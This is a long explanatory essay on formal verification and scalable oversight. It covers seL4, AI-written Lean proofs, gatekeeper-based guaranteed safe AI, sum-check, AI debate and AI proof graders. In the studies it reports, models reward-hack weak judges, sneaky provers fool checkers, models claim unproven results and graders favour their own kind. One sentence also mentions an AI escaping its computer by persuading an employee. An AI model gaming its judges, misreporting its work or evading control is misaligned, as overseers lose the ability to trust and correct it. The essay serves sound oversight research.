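The seL4 team also assumes that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but considers this much less likely to cause trouble than the assumptions in the table. That seems right for a team that was trying to find its own mistakes. The assumption would be less safe if the proof came from someone looking for bugs in the checker, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed.

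The specification may be wrong too. Klein and colleagues accept a cynic's point that the proof shows only that the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They reply that mistakes are easier to find in the specification because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation.

OpenAI's mathematics release had a similar problem with formal statements that didn't match the announced theorems. Mathematicians can settle whether a statement matches its theorem by reading the definitions. But people may not know exactly what they want from an operating system until they have used it. The seL4 project therefore still tests verified code, partly to find out whether the specification describes what its developers intended.

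### Whether verified software has fewer errors

Outsiders can judge this method by whether verified programs fail, without having to assess its theory. The clearest evidence comes from compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one version printed 12 and another 15, at least one compiler had made a mistake. A novice could run this test because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

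Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues had largely proved correct in Rocq. Their testing tool, Csmith, found errors in a part of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. In about six years of processor time, it found no errors in CompCert's verified middle section like those it had found in the middle sections of all the other compilers.

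seL4 has a similar record. The project says that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, despite hundreds of tests for every change and more than a decade of real use. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the startup code. This is the project's own account, but the code is public, so anyone who found an error in the verified part could show it to others.

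*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, describes a search for errors that remain after proof. A distributed system is a group of computers that must stay consistent even when messages get lost or machines fail. By testing and reading the code, the researchers found 16 bugs in three such systems that had correctness proofs. Some could crash a server or return wrong results. None was in the protocols, the rules that keep the computers consistent, although such errors are common in unverified systems. The bugs arose because the proofs relied on false assumptions, mostly where verified code met the unverified code that handled files and network messages.

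A proof removes errors from the part of the system that the model describes. The remaining errors are in the specification, in unverified code, or in what the model assumes about the machine and its surroundings. People can find some of these by reading, but they eventually have to run the system and observe it. So verified software needs empirical feedback, unlike a theorem about numbers.

A novice is still much better off than with an ordinary program. They can ask whether the proof checks and whether a short list of assumptions is true, rather than whether 8,700 lines of C are right. Anyone can rerun the proof check. The novice needs engineers to judge the assumptions, but those engineers have the kind of track record Goldman describes, because people can see whether chips and network cards work.

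### What changed when AI could write the proofs

seL4's proof took about nine times as long as its design and code, so few companies wanted to imitate it. AI has reduced this cost enormously, at least for small programs. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer describes writing a simple decompressor in Lean and asking language models to prove four properties of a table it builds. Several models did so in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to change the code to make it easier to reason about, and the programmer warns that the cost may grow quickly in larger systems.

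A larger example is zlib, a compression library that many programs use. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes how Claude rewrote it in Lean with little human guidance. The new version, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. The work took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof, according to AI Engineer (2026). The main theorem is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level,

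decompress(compress(data)) = data.

So compressing and then decompressing data won't lose any of it, if the rest of the machine works. But the equation doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is smaller, since a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it. Nor does it cover damaged or malicious files that compress didn't produce. Other theorems and tests can fill such gaps, but people have to notice them first.

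*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude was told to look for weaknesses in lean-zip, with the theorems and documentation removed so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the program on more than 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs in places the proofs didn't cover.

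One bug was in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24 bytes of memory. It computes this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the size declared in a file is n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum comes to 23. The runtime then allocates 23 bytes and may write far more, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could list an enormous size for its contents, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. Both bugs fit the pattern from seL4 and CompCert, though here AI both wrote the proof and ran the tests that found the bugs.

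Other projects start from code that people already use. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and have AI systems help prove it correct. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents wrote the specifications as well as the proofs. They proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are good evidence that the work was useful, but the number of theorems is weaker evidence because agents that choose their own specifications can choose easy ones.

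### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

If proofs can protect a computer from hostile programs, perhaps they could also protect people from a dangerous AI system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
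- A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The AI system could propose a plan along with a proof, and a "gatekeeper" would block any plan whose proof failed, so nobody would have to understand the system or trust its intentions. The same arrangement lets a kernel check a proof from an unknown author.

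Suppose an AI system controls the water level in a tank. Every minute it halves the distance between the actual level and the target, and then rain or leaks move the level by up to 1 cm. If the level starts within 2 cm of the target, it stays within 2 cm forever, because halving the distance leaves at most 1 cm and the rain or leaks add at most 1 cm. The 2 cm range is a certificate. Finding such a range for a complicated system may take a lot of work, but a single check of it covers every future minute. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, hopes that AI can find such certificates for systems like power grids, where a person couldn't write one by hand.

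Suppose a storm moves the level by 1.5 cm in a minute. Starting from 2 cm away, the level could end up 2.5 cm from the target. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model was wrong about the weather. With a more cautious model that allows for 1.5 cm, the proof would guarantee only that the level stays within 3 cm of the target, since half of 3 cm, plus 1.5 cm, is 3 cm. That guarantee is safer to rely on but less useful. If the tank overflows at 2.5 cm above the target, the guarantee doesn't show that the tank is safe.

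### Objections and replies

One objection is that nobody has a formal definition of harm. A mathematician can say exactly what would count as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but no one can list everything that would harm a person. If the specification omits some kind of harm, plans that cause it will pass verification. People also disagree about which risks are acceptable. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* notes that a specification for a voting system or an AI safety monitor encodes values. Writing the specification formally lets everyone inspect those values but doesn't settle whose values to use.

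Supporters can reply that a specification needn't define harm in general. For a power grid, it could set a limit on the probability of a blackout. Ammann suggests comparing the probability of a harmful outcome with what it would be if the AI did nothing, which makes sense because some blackouts will happen anyway. Under her programme, the people affected would also help decide which risks are acceptable. This reply works well for power grids, since engineers largely agree on what a blackout is, but much less well for a general-purpose assistant, which could harm people through bad advice or manipulation.

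Critics also doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson discusses a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that it never makes anything harmful, we would have to know what any DNA sequence could do inside a human body. Biologists are far from having a model that can predict this, and nobody can calculate how a person will react to a persuasive message, either.

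It would be much easier to prove that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list, because that is a claim about software and a few components, much like the claims about seL4. But experts must decide which sequences belong on the list, and they can learn this only from biology. The proof would show only that the machine follows their judgment, which could still be wrong. An AI system that talks to people about anything they like also has no obvious equivalent of an approved list.

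World models can also include uncertainty, as the cautious model of the water tank did. This helps when people can set limits on what they don't know. For a new virus or a financial panic, limits wide enough to be trustworthy may be so wide that no useful plan passes.

Dickson raises a different problem with giving these proofs to other people. Someone who receives a proof about prime numbers has everything they need to check it, but with a proof about a machine they must also find out whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes and whether anyone has tampered with it. In Easwaran's terms, the mathematical part transfers but the claim about the machine doesn't. Ammann accepts that this is a problem and says that a recipient needs good reason to trust that a proof applies to "the system in question, and not some other system".

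### The programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple led it at first. According to a 2025 ARIA call for proposals, the programme has a budget of £59 million and aims to show how to build gatekeepers that reduce the risks from other AI systems.

The programme has since dropped its plan to develop specialized AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for specialized AI to tools for writing and checking formal models. In spring 2026, ARIA (2026) reported that Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann.

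Ammann also wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, due to finish at the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann cites seL4 as a precedent because it and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers in an earlier American military programme, which used real systems such as a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the connections that power grids and water systems use.

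*Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods? (2026)*, a newsletter that supports the programme, calls the original plan "controversial scifi" and expects the new leadership to concentrate on securing AI systems' computers and software. That would be useful even if no one can define harm. An AI system trying to escape from its computer, for instance, would have fewer bugs to exploit if the operating system were verified, though it could still persuade an employee to let it out.

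Ammann attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, rather than to the critics' objections. But the new focus avoids the worst of those objections, because engineers design computers to follow written rules and so have a much better model of a firewall than of a human body. The programme still lists harder subjects, including medical devices, epidemics and the climate, as possible later applications. For some scientific models, Ammann suggests checking consistency instead of correctness, since nobody has a complete description of the real system to compare them with.

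## Interactive proofs and AI debate: checking claims too long to read

Lean's kernel reads a whole proof before accepting it, and the gatekeepers in the Safeguarded AI programme would do the same. But some arguments are too long for anyone to read, and others depend on human judgment, which a kernel can't supply. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with far more. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one, because the prover can't predict the verifier's questions. Some AI safety researchers hope to give people a similar way to check AI systems that know more than they do.

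### Checking a sum without adding it up

The standard example is the sum-check protocol, which four computer scientists devised around 1990. Let g(x, y) = 3x + 2xy + y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The prover claims that the four possible values of g add up to 10, which is true because they are 0, 3, 1 and 6. A verifier can easily add four values directly, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ values, more than 10³⁰.

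Both parties calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The exchange goes like this:

1. The prover adds up g for y = 0 and y = 1, leaves x as an unknown X, and sends the result, 8X + 1. The verifier tries X = 0 and X = 1, gets 1 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates 8 × 5 + 1 = 41. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41.
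3. The prover sends g(5, Y), which is 15 + 11Y. The verifier tries Y = 0 and Y = 1, gets 15 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 41.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and calculates 15 + 11 × 7 = 92. It then works out g(5, 7) = 15 + 70 + 7 = 92 for itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

The verifier calculated g only once. With 100 variables, the exchange would take 100 rounds, but the verifier would still need only one value of g.

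Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 12. The true line, 8X + 1, would fail the check in step 1, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 10X + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, even modulo 101, because 101 is prime. These two meet only at X = 0. If the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 51 instead of 41, and the prover has to defend the false sum 51 with another false line. It might send 15 + 21Y, which meets the true line only at Y = 0. If the verifier then picks 7, this line gives 162, which is 61 modulo 101. But g(5, 7) is 92, so the verifier rejects the claim.

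The prover's lie goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick the point where a false line meets the true one. The chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round, so at most 2/101 overall, or about 2%. Running the protocol three times with fresh random numbers reduces the chance that the lie goes undetected every time to less than one in 100,000. Using a larger prime reduces the chance much faster than repeating the protocol does.

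### What a verifier can learn this way

A polynomial like g can encode a practical question. For example, a school's programmer could write one that equals 1 for every exam timetable without clashes and 0 for every other timetable. The sum is then the number of timetables without clashes. If that number is zero, there may be no short certificate of this, but a prover can still convince the school by sum-check, provided the prime is large enough.

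Adi Shamir showed how far this method extends with a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a verifier can settle in a reasonable time by questioning an untrusted prover. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. As with NP, "reasonable" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Shamir proved that the two classes are the same. They include all of NP and questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

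The PCP theorem says that we can rewrite any written proof that a computer can check quickly so that a verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits of it. Three bits are enough for a useful check (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*), and repeating the check raises the verifier's confidence to any level short of certainty. Spot checks of an ordinary proof, such as Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, can easily miss a single error. In the rewritten form, any attempt to prove a false claim contains errors throughout, so a few random checks will probably find one.

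### Why the verifier has to choose the numbers

Sum-check fails if the prover knows the random numbers in advance. A prover who knew that the verifier would pick 5 could support the false sum of 12 by sending the polynomial 19X + 47. The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 47 and 66, which add up to 113, or 12 modulo 101. At 5 it gives 142, or 41 modulo 101, which is also the correct polynomial's value at 5. After that the prover can answer honestly and pass every remaining check.

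A written record of the exchange therefore proves little to someone who wasn't there. The record with 19X + 47 passes every check, as an honest one does, and a reader can't tell whether the verifier picked 5 before or after the prover sent the line. Easwaran made the same complaint about the Miller–Rabin test for primes. The computer scientist Randy Pollack had put it more bluntly, writing "I must watch you flip the coins" in an email discussion that Fallis (1997) quotes in *More on conclusiveness of proofs*.

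Fallis defended such tests, partly because very long proofs can be less certain. A random test can mislead people who did everything right. A deductive proof with every step written out can't, but published proofs skip steps, so they lack that guarantee too. Easwaran grants all this but answers that transferable proofs benefit the mathematical community rather than the individual, because others can recheck them without trusting anyone. Fallis later acknowledged in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that his original argument had considered only individuals.

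Easwaran also considers having everyone take their "random" numbers from one public list, such as the digits of π. This stops an author from choosing convenient test numbers, but an author who can choose the number being tested could search for a composite one that passes. Jackson prefers to let readers run their own trials. This works in an interactive proof because the verifier makes a fresh choice after the prover has committed to an answer. Fallis is right that this gives the verifier excellent evidence, but as Easwaran points out, the verifier can't pass that evidence on just by publishing the record.

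Cryptographers have found a partial way around this. They calculate each "random" number from a hash of the prover's latest message, so the prover can't know the number before choosing the message, and any reader can repeat the calculation. A dishonest prover working modulo 101 could try false lines until one worked, so real systems use much larger numbers.

### Debate between AI systems

In sum-check, the verifier has to calculate g(5, 7) even though the original claim was only about zeros and ones. It can do this because g has a formula, but human judgment doesn't have one. Suppose g(x, y) is a lawyer's verdict on a contract, where x is 1 if the contract includes a certain clause and 0 if it doesn't. The lawyer can't give a verdict at x = 5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false for calculations that consult a "black box", a source of answers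 whose workings nobody can see, but that efficient checking is still possible if two provers compete.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had proposed such a competition in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most useful true things, and developers train both systems to win.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge asks her how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so Alice must get at least one of them wrong to reach her total. Bob, who must be able to count the primes himself, says which one is wrong. They then split that half and repeat the process. After at most 20 splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without counting any primes.

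A judge alone can answer only easy questions. If one AI system supplies certificates, the judge can answer questions in NP. In a two-step debate, the judge can find out whether Alice has a statement that survives every reply from Bob. Each further step adds another layer of reply, and Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play and enough steps, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE. Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result holds when the judge is a black box.

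However, perfect play is hard to achieve. The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. The debaters must also be about equally capable, or the stronger one could tell lies that the other can't expose. And the judge has to get the last step right, even when the correct answer contradicts something the judge already believes.

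Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference that the judge can check without knowing what all the words mean. Because Alice called this the first mistake, she can't move on to another lemma if she loses. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about settling the question this way, and the unease is justified. Scholze, Stix and Mochizuki narrowed their dispute from about 500 pages to one corollary, but never reached a step that an outsider could judge.

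In their own, much simpler experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters revealed three pixels each, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge sided with the honest debater for 88.9% of the images, even when the liar could pick the most convincing of the nine wrong digits. The honest debater's share fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, so having to commit early hurts a liar here, as it does in sum-check.

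### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest debater can succeed with an argument so tangled that nobody can find the flaw, even if everyone knows there is one. From 1876 to 1903, mathematicians knew that 2⁶⁷ − 1 wasn't prime but didn't know its factors. A debater who claimed that it was prime could have split the possible factors into ranges, said that no range contained a factor, and challenged an opponent to identify one that did.

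The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids this by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper calls this doubly efficient debate, because an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing and the judge needs far less. The honest debater has the advantage even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

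One version of debate uses probabilities because judges don't always agree. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of ratings needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but depends on how much small changes in people's judgments could change the conclusion. They also formalized this theorem in Lean. The published protocol isn't practical, though, because its constants are large enough that a single objection could require millions of ratings. The method also works only for arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time.

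In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice can leave most of the argument unwritten. She splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says exactly one is false and gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the part is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Because Alice can't locate the flaw either, she can't gain on average by challenging Bob's estimates, and Bob has still told the judge that her claim is false.

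Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice, as long as she splits claims into a few parts at a time. But an honest Alice can lose if her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts. A conclusion is ρ-stable if it has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a more stable conclusion. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this is 4-stable, because at least a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A proof with 1,000 steps is 1,000-stable, since one false step can ruin it. This kind of debate is therefore better suited to claims with much overlapping evidence than to mathematical proofs, which a kernel can check in full.

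The main theorem of the 2025 paper contained an error caused by the paper's definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers support a claim, when most don't. She must then be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has more than a one-in-four chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If Alice had said that only 50 of the 99 supported it, Bob would win by pointing out that a single mistake could reverse the majority.

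If the debate takes three such rounds to reach something a person can judge, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch it about 99% of the time, while checking every branch would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 items. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the 2025 protocol's holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

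Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that we can count on having two equally capable AI systems, one of which tells the truth, so they use a single prover. Earlier work had shown that a single prover can't work for every calculation that relies on human judgments. If the conclusion depends on every one of a million judgments, the verifier has to check them all. But suppose the conclusion can be false only if more than 10% of the judgments are wrong. Then, if it is false, checking 44 judgments at random will find a wrong one 99% of the time, whether there are a thousand or a million. Chen and colleagues supply the harder part, a way to make sure that the prover combined the judgments correctly. One of their examples is a legal contract, which seems a poor fit because a single bad clause can be very expensive.

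### Experiments with human and model judges

The mathematics assumes that the judge gets small questions right, so researchers have tested whether real judges do. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on school math problems. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that a smaller model accepted, a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong ones that fooled it, and the smaller model learned to tell them apart. As training continued, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. A small model can therefore stand in for a human reader during training, but the same training can also teach a model to deceive people.

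Training a model to be easy to check can also make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solution in a form that is easier to check. The paper leaves careful tests with human readers to later work.

In the best-known debate experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge couldn't see, and could show the judge short quotations from it. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people, and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and model judges were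 right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to imitate the debaters' superior knowledge, but it also lets them quote the story, and a quotation is a kind of certificate that most difficult questions don't have. Later in 2024, another group found that debate didn't consistently beat simply asking the judge when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

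Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hidden texts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Across several versions of the experiment, 507 people took part, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements before and after the debate.

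| Who judged, and how | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, voting after a debate with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

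The improvement for people is encouraging because it came from correcting mistaken beliefs, which Irving and colleagues had worried about. But judging from the percentages, the basic debate had only about 90 judges, too few to show that 57.6% accuracy is better than the 50% expected from guessing. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, since 75% of the judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right, though only about a quarter of judges were that confident. The results for models are mixed. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the decline for Gemma is too large for that explanation.

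Judges can also respond to style rather than substance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used debates in which a model had to keep the facts, evidence and conclusion of each turn fixed while changing how the argument connected them. The paper's conclusion is pessimistic, as its title suggests.

Developers would mainly use debate to train AI systems, and a system in training has many chances to find a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style math problems. The judge that set its rewards was a weaker model that could solve only about 67% of the problems. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also acted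 as a critic and argued against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the rewards were based on the correct answers.

Two percentage points isn't much, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more in practice, because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. The critic could also write at most 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

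How well debate works also depends on how much more capable the debaters are than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

### What a human judge can still guarantee

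Random choices work just as well when the verifier is a person. A judge can decide which part of an argument to examine after the AI system has committed to all of it, or put the same question to separate copies of the system that can't coordinate their answers. The calculation with 44 random checks also holds, as long as the judge recognizes a wrong answer when they see one. If a claim breaks into parts that a person can judge, a debate can still reduce a long dispute to a short one.

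The bound of 2/101 doesn't carry over to human judges. It holds because two lines meet at most once, and no similar fact limits how often a person will believe a false statement. Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all share a misconception, the majority will be wrong too. A debater trained to win has reason to look for such misconceptions, just as a dishonest prover looks for a bug that two proof checkers share.

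Debate also can't guarantee that every true claim will be accepted. An honest debater may lose because the evidence is delicate or because the argument can't be broken into parts that a person can judge. Such losses are inconvenient but fairly safe, as long as people treat the claim as "not shown" rather than "false".

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what else a developer would need to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system that does research from sabotaging its company's work. The system must have learned to debate well, doing well in debates must mean that it is mostly honest, and it must stay that way in use. If the judge is good enough, the theorems help show that winning debates goes with honesty, but they don't help show that training succeeded or how the system will behave later. The last condition is that the setting can tolerate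 some errors, so a developer can't rely on debate alone where a single successful lie would be a disaster.

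## AI graders of proofs written in ordinary language

Having one AI model grade another's proof is simpler than a debate, in which a judge chooses between two AI systems. Each step of a mathematical proof either follows or doesn't, and in principle anyone could settle a disagreement about a step by writing it out for a kernel to check. But authors leave steps out when they write proofs in ordinary language, and an AI grader can overlook an error just as a human referee can.

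A grader can go wrong by passing a bad proof or by rejecting a good one. Kernels almost never pass a bad proof, but they routinely reject otherwise sound arguments because of a single missing detail.

AI graders are attractive because formal checks don't cover everything. *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that most open problems call for a general proof rather than an object like Alpöge's map that anyone can test. Much current research also needs definitions that Mathlib lacks.

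### Right answers with wrong proofs

By early 2025, AI models did about as well as top human competitors in contests that require only numerical answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. Each model tried each problem four times. Two experts independently graded every solution out of 7, so a perfect set of six solutions would have scored 42.

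The best model averaged 12.6, and seven of the eleven averaged 2 or less. Three of the top four were released after the problems were public, so their training data may have included solutions.

Problem 5 shows how a model can get the answer without a proof. The numbers of ways to choose 0, 1, 2, …, n things from n are each raised to the power k, added up and divided by n + 1, and the task is to find every k for which the result is a whole number for all n. When n = 2, the result is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which is a whole number exactly when k is even. Trying small values of n therefore rules out odd k and suggests the right answer, which is all even k. But a proof must also show that even k work for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points on this problem. Petrov and colleagues found that models often noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held.

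The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Human contestants usually know when they haven't.

Petrov and colleagues then had three of the models grade the solutions. Each grader had the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded answer. Averaging the scores they report gives:

| Grader | Average score for the eleven models, out of 42 | Model with the highest score |
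| --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) |
| o4-mini | 9.4 | o4-mini |
| Claude 3.7 | 17.5 | o4-mini |
| o3-mini | 18.7 | QwQ, which the experts gave 1.2 |

OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the experts, but it favored solutions by OpenAI models by about 41%. This bias is a reason for caution whenever a model reviews another copy of itself, as happened with the 200 conjectures that Jenne and colleagues gave to GPT models.

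The models' own proofs improved quickly. In July 2025, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned the equivalent of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Litt, 2026, *A beginning for mathematics*). Each solved five of the six problems. People graded those proofs, so the result did not show that AI could grade them.

### Training a grader and a prover together

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained to do both. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the training:

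1. The team collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.
2. The team trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and predict the experts' score. If the experts gave s and the verifier gave s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.
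3. This left a loophole, because the verifier could earn the full reward on a bad proof by giving it 0 and inventing a fault. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's criticisms, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that inventing faults no longer paid.
4. The team trained a prover, with the verifier's score as its reward. The prover tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them. So the team also made it grade its own work, and rewarded it for doing this accurately.
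5. As the prover improved, the team used its new proofs to retrain the verifier, and then repeated the cycle.

In step 4, let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the prover's own score for it, and m the meta-verifier's score for the prover's self-assessment. The prover's reward is

0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |s′ − s|).

If the self-assessment is otherwise faultless, so that m = 1, this gives:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
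| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that can't solve a problem therefore earns more reward by admitting it than by claiming its proof is correct, as long as the verifier notices the error. But s is only the verifier's assessment, so a bad proof earns the same full reward as a good one if both the verifier and the meta-verifier miss the error.

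The team retrained the verifier to close such gaps. In the last two rounds, no person labeled the new proofs. The verifier checked each proof many times, and when it reported a fault, the meta-verifier voted on whether the fault was real. Confirmed faults lowered the proof's score, and a proof with no confirmed faults got a 1. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Still, if the verifier always misses some kind of error, this procedure will label proofs containing it as correct and train the next verifier to accept them.

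Repeated reading helps only with errors that the verifier has some chance of catching. If each reading has a 5% chance of finding an error, 64 independent readings will all miss it about 4% of the time.

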